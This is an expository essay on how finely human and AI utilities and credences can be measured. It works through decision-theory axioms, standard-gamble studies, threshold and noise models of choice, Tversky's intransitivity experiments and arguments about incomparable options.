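# Graded comparison of options: how precise the utility and confidence values of humans and AI systems can be

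## What it means to compare options by degree

Comparing options by degree means giving each one a number and treating the size of the numbers as meaningful, as well as their order. Doctors do this when they weigh treatments, and engineers do it when they build a program that picks the action with the highest score. The numbers can be utilities or credences. A utility expresses how good an option or outcome is, with higher numbers for better ones. A credence expresses how strongly an agent (anything that makes choices, human or not) believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone can write either number to as many digits as they like, so a long decimal is weak evidence that its writer can tell options apart that finely.

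Suppose a patient choosing between two treatment plans scores an operation at 7.31 and a course of drugs at 7.34 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people would trust the 7, and the hundredths are often just an accident of arithmetic. But standard decision theory does define what the hundredths mean and provides a procedure for checking them. From that procedure, we can work out fairly exactly how much work it would take to establish them.

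### Order and distance

An option is anything the patient could choose, and her preference order is the ranking she gets by comparing options in pairs. If she can compare every pair and her comparisons never run in a circle, a finite list of her options can be numbered so that the ones she prefers get higher numbers. Numbers that represent only this order are called ordinal utilities, and any renumbering that keeps the order is equally correct. As ordinal utilities, 1 and 1,000 would describe the two plans just as well as 7.31 and 7.34.

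Numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough to compare options that involve chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One prospect offers even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first prospect. Relabelling the top outcome 10 instead of 5 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, which favours the second.

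Some theorists, the ordinalists, concluded that utility has no numerical size. The textbook chapter *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened the idea of maximising average utility. Frank Ramsey solved the problem in 1926 by looking at how an agent chooses when the outcome is uncertain, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of this approach in 1944. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery's expected utility (each prize's utility times its chance, added up) is 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok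 is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

A utility scale is cardinal if the differences between its values can be compared. Its zero and unit are still arbitrary, so a gap of 0.03 is meaningful only relative to other gaps on the same patient's scale. The same gap on another patient's scale may represent a much larger or smaller difference.

### How the axioms lead to unlimited precision

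Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices between gambles fit this picture exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
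- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not change how they compare.

An agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility on a cardinal scale. The proof does not assume that the agent is human. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* introduces preferences over gambles with the example of a robot that has a 5% chance of being damaged in the coffee room and a 1% chance at a vending machine. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine what the robot should do.

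If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise has expected utility *p*. An agent comparing this gamble with an intermediate outcome of utility *u* must therefore prefer the gamble when *p* is above *u* and the outcome when *p* is below *u*, and can be indifferent only when *p* equals *u*. For example, if *u* is 0.731, the agent takes the gamble at 0.731000001 and refuses it at 0.730999999. The continuity axiom guarantees that this exact point exists, completeness rules out a band of "about the same" around it, and no axiom sets a smallest difference.

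Many people object to continuity, saying they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. This is a good answer to the claim that no risk is small enough, but it shows only that some risks are acceptable and others are not. It gives no reason to expect a boundary between them that is precise to nine decimal places. That precision requires completeness, which many philosophers do not accept as a requirement of rationality.

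### The standard gamble as a measuring procedure

Health economists use the theorem to measure utilities with a method called the standard gamble. A respondent compares a certain state of health with a treatment that brings full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the respondent is indifferent, and that *p* is the utility of the state. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* says the method has the strongest theoretical background of the choice-based methods because it rests on expected utility. The gamble can also use outcomes other than full health and death. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, it could be between an excellent and a poor breast reconstruction, with a good one as the certain alternative.

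Let 10 on the patient's scale stand for full health and 0 for immediate death. Her 7.31 is then a claim about behaviour: she would be indifferent between life after the operation and a gamble with a 73.1% chance of full health. An interviewer who always asks about the middle of the remaining interval would get these answers from her, if the claim is true:

| Question | Chance of full health in the gamble | Her choice | Interval left for *p* |
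|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | operation | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | operation | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | operation | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.7188 | operation | 0.7188 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.7344 | gamble | 0.7188 to 0.7344 |
| 7 | 0.7266 | operation | 0.7266 to 0.7344 |

Each answer halves the interval, so *n* answers leave a width of 1/2ⁿ. Seven leave 1/128, a little under 0.01, and twenty would leave less than a millionth. The drug plan, at 0.734, would draw the same seven answers, and the same eighth. The two plans part only at the ninth question, where the gamble offers 0.7324: she should take it over the operation and refuse it in favour of the drugs. So her last digit costs nine consistent answers per plan. (Asking her outright which plan she prefers takes one question, but it yields only the order.)

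Interviewers usually stop well before that. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* changed the risk of death in steps of 1%, shown as blackened faces in a grid of 100. In a Korean survey on colorectal cancer, *Estimating utility weights and quality-adjusted life year loss*, the smallest step was 5%, so a true value of 0.731 could only be placed between 0.70 and 0.75. A related method, the time trade-off, asks how many years of life a person would give up for perfect health. With a 20-year span and one-year steps, as in the cognitive impairment study, each step is worth 0.05. These step sizes are limits of the instruments, and respondents may be able to make finer distinctions or only coarser ones.

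### When answers near the indifference point vary

Halving works only if every answer is right, and the questions get harder as it goes on. In question 6, the patient has to tell 0.731 from 0.7344. If she mistakenly picks the operation, the search moves up to the interval from 0.7344 to 0.75, which doesn't contain her indifference point. If she then answers question 7 correctly, the procedure ends with an interval from 0.7344 to 0.7422, which is wrong but exactly as narrow as the one she would have reached without the mistake. The width depends on the number of questions, and an interviewer who asks each question once cannot tell whether she would answer the same way again.

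In 1949, at Harvard, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran the experiment that became the first published attempt to measure utility along von Neumann and Morgenstern's lines. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, their subjects accepted or refused bets that would lose them 5 cents or win them a stated sum. Subjects sometimes changed their minds when offered the same bet again. Mosteller and Nogee wrote that people "are not so consistent about preference and indifference" as the axioms assume, and they counted a subject as indifferent at the sum where he accepted half the time. One undergraduate answered so erratically that they could draw no curve for him. The half-the-time rule produces a single number from inconsistent answers, but that number is the middle of a range of sums in which the subject sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses. The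 wider that range is, the less finely his choices can separate two options.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) got steadier answers in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*. They had nineteen Stanford students gamble with their wages, in one-cent steps, to find sums of money spaced equally in utility. Within a session, the students almost always repeated their choices. The experimenters attributed this mainly to the simplicity of the offers and partly to the size of a cent relative to the stakes, which presumably meant that few offers were close enough to a student's indifference point to make him hesitate. But each new point on the scale depended on the bounds for earlier points, so the rounding error accumulated. For one student, the bounds were 1 cent apart for the first sum determined, 7 cents apart for a later one, and 13 cents apart for the last.

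Davidson and colleagues also pointed out that anyone can assign numbers from a set of indifference answers, but the numbers measure something only if they predict further choices. This applies directly to the patient's last digit. If four outcomes get 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the lowest pair should match the gap between the highest pair, and a suitable gamble can test that. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had proposed a test of this sort in 1948, which Moscati works through. In his example, $500 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1. Someone who finds $600 as good as a 60% chance of $1,000 (and $500 otherwise) gives $600 a utility of 0.6. If the same person finds $1,000 as good as a 20% chance of $10,000 (and $500 otherwise), then $10,000 has utility 5. A 12% chance of $10,000 (and $500 otherwise) should therefore be as good as $600, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. If it is not, either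 the numbers or the theory behind them is wrong.

Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the checks, within the experiment's bounds. Two of the other four had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. When the experimenters repeated the measurement with eight of the students days or weeks later, 23 of 48 pairs of bounds were identical and 42 of 48 overlapped. This shows good stability at a resolution of a few cents but gives no evidence about tenths of a cent.

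Health utilities look less stable than that. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon repeated a standard gamble after three or four weeks. The average value moved by only 0.0092, but six of the 21 reversed the order of the two worst states, and the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated values match perfectly, was 0.667. A group average can therefore be stable to within a hundredth even when individual values change much more.

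*Reliability of the quality of life-aged care consumers (QOL-ACC) and EQ-5D-5L* estimates a "smallest detectable change" for utility scores, meaning the smallest shift in one person's score that stands out from random error. The usual formula is 1.96 × √2 × *s* × √(1 − *r*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *r* is the intraclass correlation. With the value of *r* from Lebanon, 0.667, and an assumed round value of 0.2 for *s*, the smallest detectable change is about 0.32. The patient's two plans differ by 0.003, roughly a hundredth of that. Scoring both plans in one sitting might cancel some of the error, but it would have to cancel nearly all of it for a difference that small to be detectable.

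Consistent data can also be misleading. The website used in *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* did not let people prefer the gamble at one chance of full health and then reject it at a higher one. The answers therefore contain no such contradictions, and we can't tell from them whether respondents would have produced any if allowed to.

### Resolution, accuracy and calibration

Resolution is the number of levels that an agent's values can meaningfully distinguish, and accuracy is how close those values are to the truth. A thermometer that always reads exactly 2.000 degrees too high can show which of two rooms is warmer to a thousandth of a degree, even though both readings are wrong. A thermometer marked only in whole degrees can always be correct to the nearest degree but can't distinguish 21.1 from 21.3. A thermometer that displays three decimals still has low resolution if its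 sensor's readings fluctuate by half a degree.

Credences are well calibrated if, for example, claims held at 80% turn out true 80% of the time. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though he never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. She is badly calibrated, but she separates the days perfectly, so anyone who knows her record can tell from her forecast whether it will rain.

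Utilities have no such record of hits and misses, so their errors are harder to catch. A person who enjoys gambling will accept the standard gamble at too low a chance, so the certain outcome will score too low. Repeating the question won't reveal the error, because the answers will agree with each other. Davidson and colleagues avoided most of this distortion by comparing gambles with other gambles instead of with sure things, but they still had to correct for it in a third of their subjects. Misjudging probabilities also distorts utilities. Early studies of betting, which Moscati reviews, suggested that bettors underrate high probabilities. A patient who hears "73%" but treats it as lower will hold out for a better gamble, so her plan will score too high.

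### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether the gap between 7.31 and 7.34 is real may be asking any of four things.

By the theorem, a precise comparison exists for any agent that satisfies the axioms. If the patient's preferences have gaps, nine forced answers will still produce a number, but it will reflect only how she answered when pressed, not any preference she had beforehand.

An agent may be unable to work out which option is better, even when there is a definite answer. A chess position has a definite value under perfect play, but for most positions no player knows it. The patient's existing beliefs and wants may likewise determine which plan is better for her, but through a calculation too long for her to carry out.

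Can an observer measure it? Steady and fine-grained preferences would stay hidden behind an instrument with 5% steps.

Whether 0.003 matters depends on the outcomes at the ends of the scale. On this scale, it is worth a 3 in 1,000 chance of getting full health instead of immediate death, which few patients would call trivial. If the scale ran from a slightly dull lunch to a slightly better one, 0.003 would be too small to justify asking even one question about it.

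## Differences too small to detect

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow only exact indifference, and they make it transitive, so if A is as good as B for an agent, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, pointed out that such preferences require almost perfect powers of discrimination, which people don't have. Two kinds of model describe less than perfect discrimination. One assumes that the judge doesn't notice differences below some threshold, and the other adds random noise to each of her judgements. The two have different implications for what an interviewer could learn by asking the same question a thousand times, so the choice between them affects how many digits of a value anyone can recover.

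### A fixed threshold

The threshold account comes from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive. His illustration was a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first holds one cube of sugar, each later cup holds a hundredth of a cube more, and the last holds five cubes. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she may still much prefer the first cup to the last. (The economist Dziewulski retells the story with steps of a single grain.)

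A semiorder represents the preferences of a judge who can't detect small differences. It uses a utility for each option and a threshold, which we can set to 1 by choosing the units. If two options' utilities differ by more than 1, the judge prefers the option with the higher utility. Otherwise she detects no difference. Suppose A has utility 0, B 0.6 and C 1.2. She can't tell A from B or B from C, since each gap is 0.6, but she prefers C to A, since that gap is 1.2.

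An ordinary utility function can't reproduce these answers, because it gives two options the same number whenever a person is indifferent between them. She is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, so all three would have the same number. The function then couldn't represent her preference for C over A.

A weaker representation is still possible, in which each option has a number and only gaps above the threshold count. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes characterised the finite semiorders in 1958, and every one of them has a representation of this kind. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) describes a more general version, in which each option has a lower and an upper utility and the judge prefers one option to another when its lower value is above the other's upper value. If all the intervals have the same width, the result is a semiorder. Some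 infinite semiorders cannot be represented on a single numerical scale with a fixed threshold, and *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) deals with these. Even for a finite set, the judge's answers don't determine the numbers exactly. With a threshold of 1, A at 0 and C at 1.2, B could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 and the judge would give the same three answers.

The threshold can also vary along the scale. For many physical magnitudes, the smallest increase that people notice is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount (Weber's law). The fraction depends on the sense, but suppose it is 20% for weight. A person holding 1 kg would then notice an increase only at 1.2 kg, and a person holding 30 kg only at about 36 kg. The threshold in kilograms grows thirtyfold over this range, but it is constant on a logarithmic scale, and the whole range contains fewer than 19 noticeable steps.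 Luce's theory allows for a varying threshold with a function that gives the smallest noticeable change at each level of utility.

### Why the threshold can't be sharp

Taken literally, a fixed threshold doesn't limit resolution. The judge can't tell A from B directly, but she prefers C to A and doesn't prefer C to B, so B must have a higher utility than A. This also works for much closer options. Suppose the threshold is 1, two options have utilities of 0 and 0.01, and a third has a utility of 1.005. She prefers the third to the first, because they differ by 1.005, but not to the second, because they differ by only 0.995. With enough reference options, an interviewer could separate any two utilities, however close.

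This is hard to believe about anyone. It works only if the threshold is perfectly sharp, so the theory no longer assumes unlimited precision in the judge's utilities but assumes it in her threshold instead. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) uses two thresholds, to match the well-known finding about perception that there is a range between the smallest difference people sometimes notice and the smallest they notice reliably. The two thresholds don't specify how often a judge notices a difference inside that range, and we need that frequency to work out what repeated questions can achieve.

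### Noise in place of a threshold

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already proposed a way to calculate it in 1927, in his law of comparative judgement. In his model, each time a judge considers an option, she perceives a value drawn from a bell curve centred on the option's true value. She picks the option with the higher perceived value. In the simplest version, the curve has the same standard deviation σ for every option, and the draws are independent. Models in which a judge chooses the option with the highest total of hidden value plus noise are called random utility models.

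Suppose A is better than B by Δ. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. She picks A whenever this difference is above zero, so

P(A over B) = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With σ = 1, she picks A about 76% of the time if the difference is 1, 52.8% if it is 0.1, and 50.3% if it is 0.01.

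On this account, every difference, however small, changes the choice rate. A discrimination threshold is then the difference at which a judge reaches a chosen level of accuracy. She needs a difference of about 0.95σ to be right 75% of the time, and about 2.3σ to be right 95% of the time. Mosteller and Nogee applied Thurstone's idea to bets with their rule that a person is indifferent to a bet she accepts half the time.

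### What another digit costs

An interviewer can ask about the same pair many times and take the majority answer. If the comparisons are independent, the numbers with σ = 1 are:

| Difference in value | Rate of choosing the better option | Comparisons needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | about 7 |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | about 850 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 85,000 |

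Suppose the better option wins each comparison with probability ½ + *e*. Over *n* comparisons, its share of the votes averages ½ + *e*, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√*n*). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, that average has to be 1.645 standard deviations above one half. So *e* = 1.645/(2√*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 0.68/*e*². For small differences, *e* is about 0.28Δ/σ, so *n* ≈ 8.5(σ/Δ)². A difference one tenth the size therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons. The first row of the table is rough, because the majority is right 94% of the time with seven comparisons and 96% with nine.

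With error-free halving, another decimal digit costs three or four more questions. Noise turns that small fixed charge into a multiplication by 100.

The patient's two treatment plans differ by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The retest correlation from Lebanon, with the same assumed spread of 0.2 between people, implies noise of about 0.115 in a single judgement, so the formula gives about 12,600 comparisons. This is probably too high, because a bad mood might lower her judgements of both plans together, and any shared error cancels when she compares them. In the general form of Thurstone's law, a correlation *r* between the two judgements multiplies the variance of their difference, and therefore the number of comparisons needed, by 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.9, she would need about 1,260.

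The inverse-square growth remains even when an algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier results. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) proved in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* that the number of comparisons such an algorithm needs to recover a complete ranking grows at least as 1/*e*², where *e* now measures how far the choice rate between neighbouring items is from one half. Further factors, which grow much more slowly, depend on the number of items and the confidence required. The bound still applies if the algorithm compares two close items with a third, as in the trick with the sharp threshold. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) has a similar bound for the easier task of sorting items into groups, such as a top two and a middle two. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under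 Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives a method for ranking options by their average utility across a panel of judges with different utilities. The sample this method needs grows as 1/*ε*², apart from a logarithmic factor, where *ε* is the precision required.

### What repetition cannot fix

These results hold only if the comparisons are independent, which is the first assumption that Ren and colleagues list. The errors must also average out, and the values must not change during measurement.

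Suppose A is better by 0.01, but the judge has a bias of 0.02 towards B. She will pick A 49.7% of the time. After 85,000 comparisons, there is a 95% chance that most of her choices favour B, so the extra data make the wrong answer look more certain. A panel of judges has the same problem if they all share the bias.

Correlated errors limit how much repetition can help. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, then *n* votes are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, which an ordinary experiment would miss, even an unlimited number of votes is equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. That isn't enough to detect a difference of 0.1, let alone 0.01. Memory is an obvious source of correlation, and it may partly explain why Davidson, Siegel and Suppes's students were so consistent within a session.

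Values can also shift during the measurement. At ten seconds each, 85,000 comparisons take about 236 hours, and a patient's condition may change in that time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that an analysis may have to allow for time when comparisons stretch over a long period. This avoids the error of treating her values as fixed, but if they are changing, her old answers become less and less informative about her current values, and collecting more answers eventually stops improving precision.

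### From choice rates to distances

Noise helps show how far apart options are, because a judge makes more mistakes on closer pairs. A judge who always picked the better option would reveal only the options' order. By Thurstone's formula, a choice rate of 76% means a gap of one noise unit, and 92% means a gap of two. This gives a cardinal scale with an arbitrary zero and the judge's own noise as its unit.

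The Bradley-Terry model does the same job with simpler arithmetic. Each option has a positive worth π, and

P(A over B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B).

The logarithms of the worths serve as utilities. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. People have since applied it to wines, fonts and academic journals, and more recently to language models. Hamilton and colleagues say that its fits are usually very similar to those of Thurstone's model.

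A derivation of the model by I. J. Good in 1955 starts from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain. If a judge picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, she must pick A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. This requirement makes the model testable. If she picks A over C 70% of the time, no set of worths will fit her choices.

Passing such tests doesn't settle what the distances mean, partly because they depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Gaps of 1 and 3 noise units on Thurstone's scale are in the ratio 3 to 1, but the same choice rates give a ratio of 3.5 to 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The analyst also has to assume that options the judge rarely confuses are far apart in value, which is wrong when two options have most of their features in common. If the patient can have her drug plan with or without free hospital parking, she will take the parking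 every time. That choice rate implies an infinite gap in value, though she gains only the price of parking. So a small difference is easy to detect if the options are otherwise identical, and the 12,600 comparisons apply only when she has to weigh unlike things against each other.

Even without that problem, large gaps take many comparisons to measure. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) gives a procedure for estimating a gap under Bradley-Terry noise. The procedure repeats the comparison until the outcome first changes and, after a run of *k* identical outcomes, estimates the gap as 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k*. A run of four gives 2.08. The estimates average out to the true gap, but the expected number of comparisons grows roughly as *e* (2.718...) raised to the gap, which is about 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. The paper gives a heuristic argument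 that this growth is unavoidable, because a nearly certain choice provides very little information about the gap's size. The usual solution is to add intermediate options and sum the smaller gaps, which works if the Bradley-Terry model holds along the whole chain.

Thresholds can also supply a unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that just-noticeable differences determine an almost unique utility function and also allow comparisons between people, an idea they credit to Edgeworth. One noticeable step counts the same for everyone. In their main result, a society whose preferences meet a weak condition must weight each person's utility by the inverse of that person's just-noticeable difference. Someone who notices steps half as large therefore gets twice the weight, though it is far from obvious that people who notice smaller differences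 should count for more.

### Placing one option on a scale

The patient who writes "7.31" is placing a single plan on a scale rather than comparing two plans side by side. Psychologists call this absolute judgement. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collects experiments on it. In one, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, identified each by a number, and then learned the right answer. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, and rarely did with four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

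Miller expressed the results in bits, where *b* bits are enough to separate 2^*b* equally likely levels. However many tones the experimenter used, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, or six levels. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water, and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. Across all the one-dimensional judgements Miller reviewed, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels, with a range of 3 to 15 levels. A scale from 0 to 10 with two decimals has 1,001 levels, or about 10 bits.

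The pointer experiment tested directly whether extra digits help. In one version, observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they could use only the positions that occurred. Their answers contained nearly the same amount of information in both versions.

Changing the range of the tones by a factor of about 20 made hardly any difference to the number of bits, so listeners who confused neighbouring tones in a wide set could separate much closer ones in a narrow set. The limit is presumably in matching sounds to remembered labels, not in the senses. It also doesn't apply to everyone. Miller mentions people with absolute pitch who can identify 50 or 60 tones, and admits that he can't explain them.

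People can identify more things when those things differ in several ways. They could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, and about 150 sounds that varied in six respects. Treatment plans also vary in many respects, so a patient can surely recognise more than seven of them. But the listeners gave six separate ratings for each sound, and recognising 150 sounds is a different skill from ranking 150 levels of one quality. A utility is a single number, so the one-dimensional limit seems the better guide to how finely a patient can rate her plans, though none of these experiments tested preferences.

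### Small steps that lead in a circle

In Luce's semiorder, preference is transitive even though indifference isn't. When options have more than one attribute, a threshold can make preference intransitive too. For example, an employer might choose the applicant with the higher IQ, but choose the more experienced one if their IQs differ by 3 points or less. Applicant X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z, but Z over X. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and looked for people who used it.

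Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. The first, *a*, offered $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the probability by 1/24, ending with *e*, which offered $4.00 with probability 11/24. The subjects saw the probabilities only as slices of a disc, so they could easily ignore a small difference. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of the pattern and kept eight, who then chose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. He mixed in unrelated gambles, which made it harder for them to remember earlier answers.

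Subject 1 picked *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but he picked *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight subjects had circular majority choices, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity at the 5% level for five of them. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his criterion for circular choices with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, as we'd expect if circular choices depend on steps small enough to ignore.

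A second experiment tailored the differences between options to each person. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated each student's threshold for ability in a first session, then built profiles for the second in which neighbouring applicants differed in ability by less than that threshold. Among the 15 students who passed the screening, 31% of triples were circular. His best transitive model predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%. None of the students had noticed their circular choices, and one who saw his own record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

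Tversky wanted to know whether anyone had reliably circular preferences, and because he screened his participants, his results can't show how common such preferences are. The bigger dispute is over whether he found any. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say the conclusion remained controversial because his analysis didn't let each participant have a different true order of preference. *Risky decision making* raises the possibility that one person's choices mix several true orders. Suppose someone ranks the options X-Y-Z on a third of occasions, Y-Z-X on another third and Z-X-Y on the rest. She will pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two-thirds of the time each, even though none of her rankings is circular.

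In a mixture like this, the rates for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X can't add up to more than 2, because no single order contains all three preferences. In Tversky's published choice rates, six of the eight subjects never exceed that limit by more than 0.15, and the other two exceed it by 0.35 on their worst triples. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of such a sum is about 0.15. An excess of 0.35 is therefore a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive at most because it is the largest of 20 sums for each person. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference.

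Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, later found stronger evidence of circular preferences, using lotteries designed so that each tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. For example, three lotteries might have these equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. Each averages 5, but the first beats the second five times out of nine, the second beats the third just as often, and so does the third against the first. With such lotteries, circular choices could be the most common pattern, even after the experimenters allowed for the possibility that preferences were transitive but choices were noisy. This is good evidence that preferences can be circular, but not that thresholds are the cause. Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, were still comparing explanations in which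 people weigh all the attributes against each other with ones in which they ignore some.

Tversky doubted that the behaviour was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives nearly the right answer, unless someone arranges the options to exploit it, as he had done in his experiments. He thought that people also decide this way outside the laboratory, and gave the example of a customer who plans to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. The customer agrees to add power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and each time the extra cost seems negligible. When further additions have brought the price to $2,593, he may realise that he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for the extras.

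## Options that cannot be ranked at all

A judge with a threshold or noisy perceptions still has a definite value for every option, so there is a right answer about which treatment plan she values more, even if it is hard to find. For some pairs, there may be no right answer. Suppose the operation would probably add years to the patient's life, while the drugs would leave her free to travel. If she has no fixed rate for trading years for freedom, her preferences don't determine whether the drugs should score 7.34 or 7.30, and another 12,600 comparisons would not settle it.

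The best-known argument that some pairs of options cannot be ranked at all has three premises, but a judge with perfectly precise values could find all three convincing.

### The small-improvement argument

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, mention a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Applied to these careers, the argument runs:

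1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.

If the two careers were equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the raise would make law the better choice. By premise 3 it doesn't, so the careers aren't equal. By premise 1, neither is better. So none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds between them. Few people would dispute premise 2, since the two legal careers differ only in pay, so the premises most open to dispute are 1 and 3.

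The philosopher Elliott Thornley's forum post *There are no coherence theorems* uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from a "preferential gap". If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding one bill to either pot makes her prefer that pot. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg might still leave her without one. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, so they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom.

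Someone with precise values could give the same answers, though. Suppose music is worth 50.2 to her, law 50 and law with the raise 50.1, and her judgement of each career has a noise of 1. She sees that the raise improves the legal career, because the two versions are otherwise identical and her errors cancel, as they did with the free hospital parking. When she compares either version of law with music, the difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is too small for her to detect. She would sincerely assert all three premises, although premise 1 would be false. Her feeling that neither career is better is therefore weak evidence that no ranking exists.

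### Four explanations of the same answers

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz took such answers at face value and treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurability, which many later writers call incomparability. On his view, all three premises are true, and reason permits the person to choose either career.

Laitinen and Sahlgren think that even things as different as a composer and a sculptor can usually be compared. Mozart and Michelangelo were both creative, for example, and Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a hopeless composer whom the philosopher Ruth Chang calls Talentlessi. An exception is the number 54 and the colour green, which cannot be compared in tastiness because neither has a taste.

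Chang uses this sort of case to argue against incomparability. The argument involves a series of composers from Talentlessi up to Mozart, each slightly more creative than the last. Michelangelo is comparable with Talentlessi, and Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Michelangelo must be comparable with every composer in the series, including Mozart. Since Michelangelo is neither better than Mozart, nor worse, nor equally good, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, parity. When two options are on a par, a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other, but a large enough improvement does.

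Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. *Parity and Comparability* adds that Chang's premise about small differences may beg the question, because it leaves very little room for incomparability. Elson's objection looks serious for reasoning that proceeds by many tiny steps, but an interviewer can ignore the dispute. Raz's view and Chang's both allow that a small improvement to one option changes nothing and a large one settles the matter, so the interviewer can't use a record of choices to tell which view is right.

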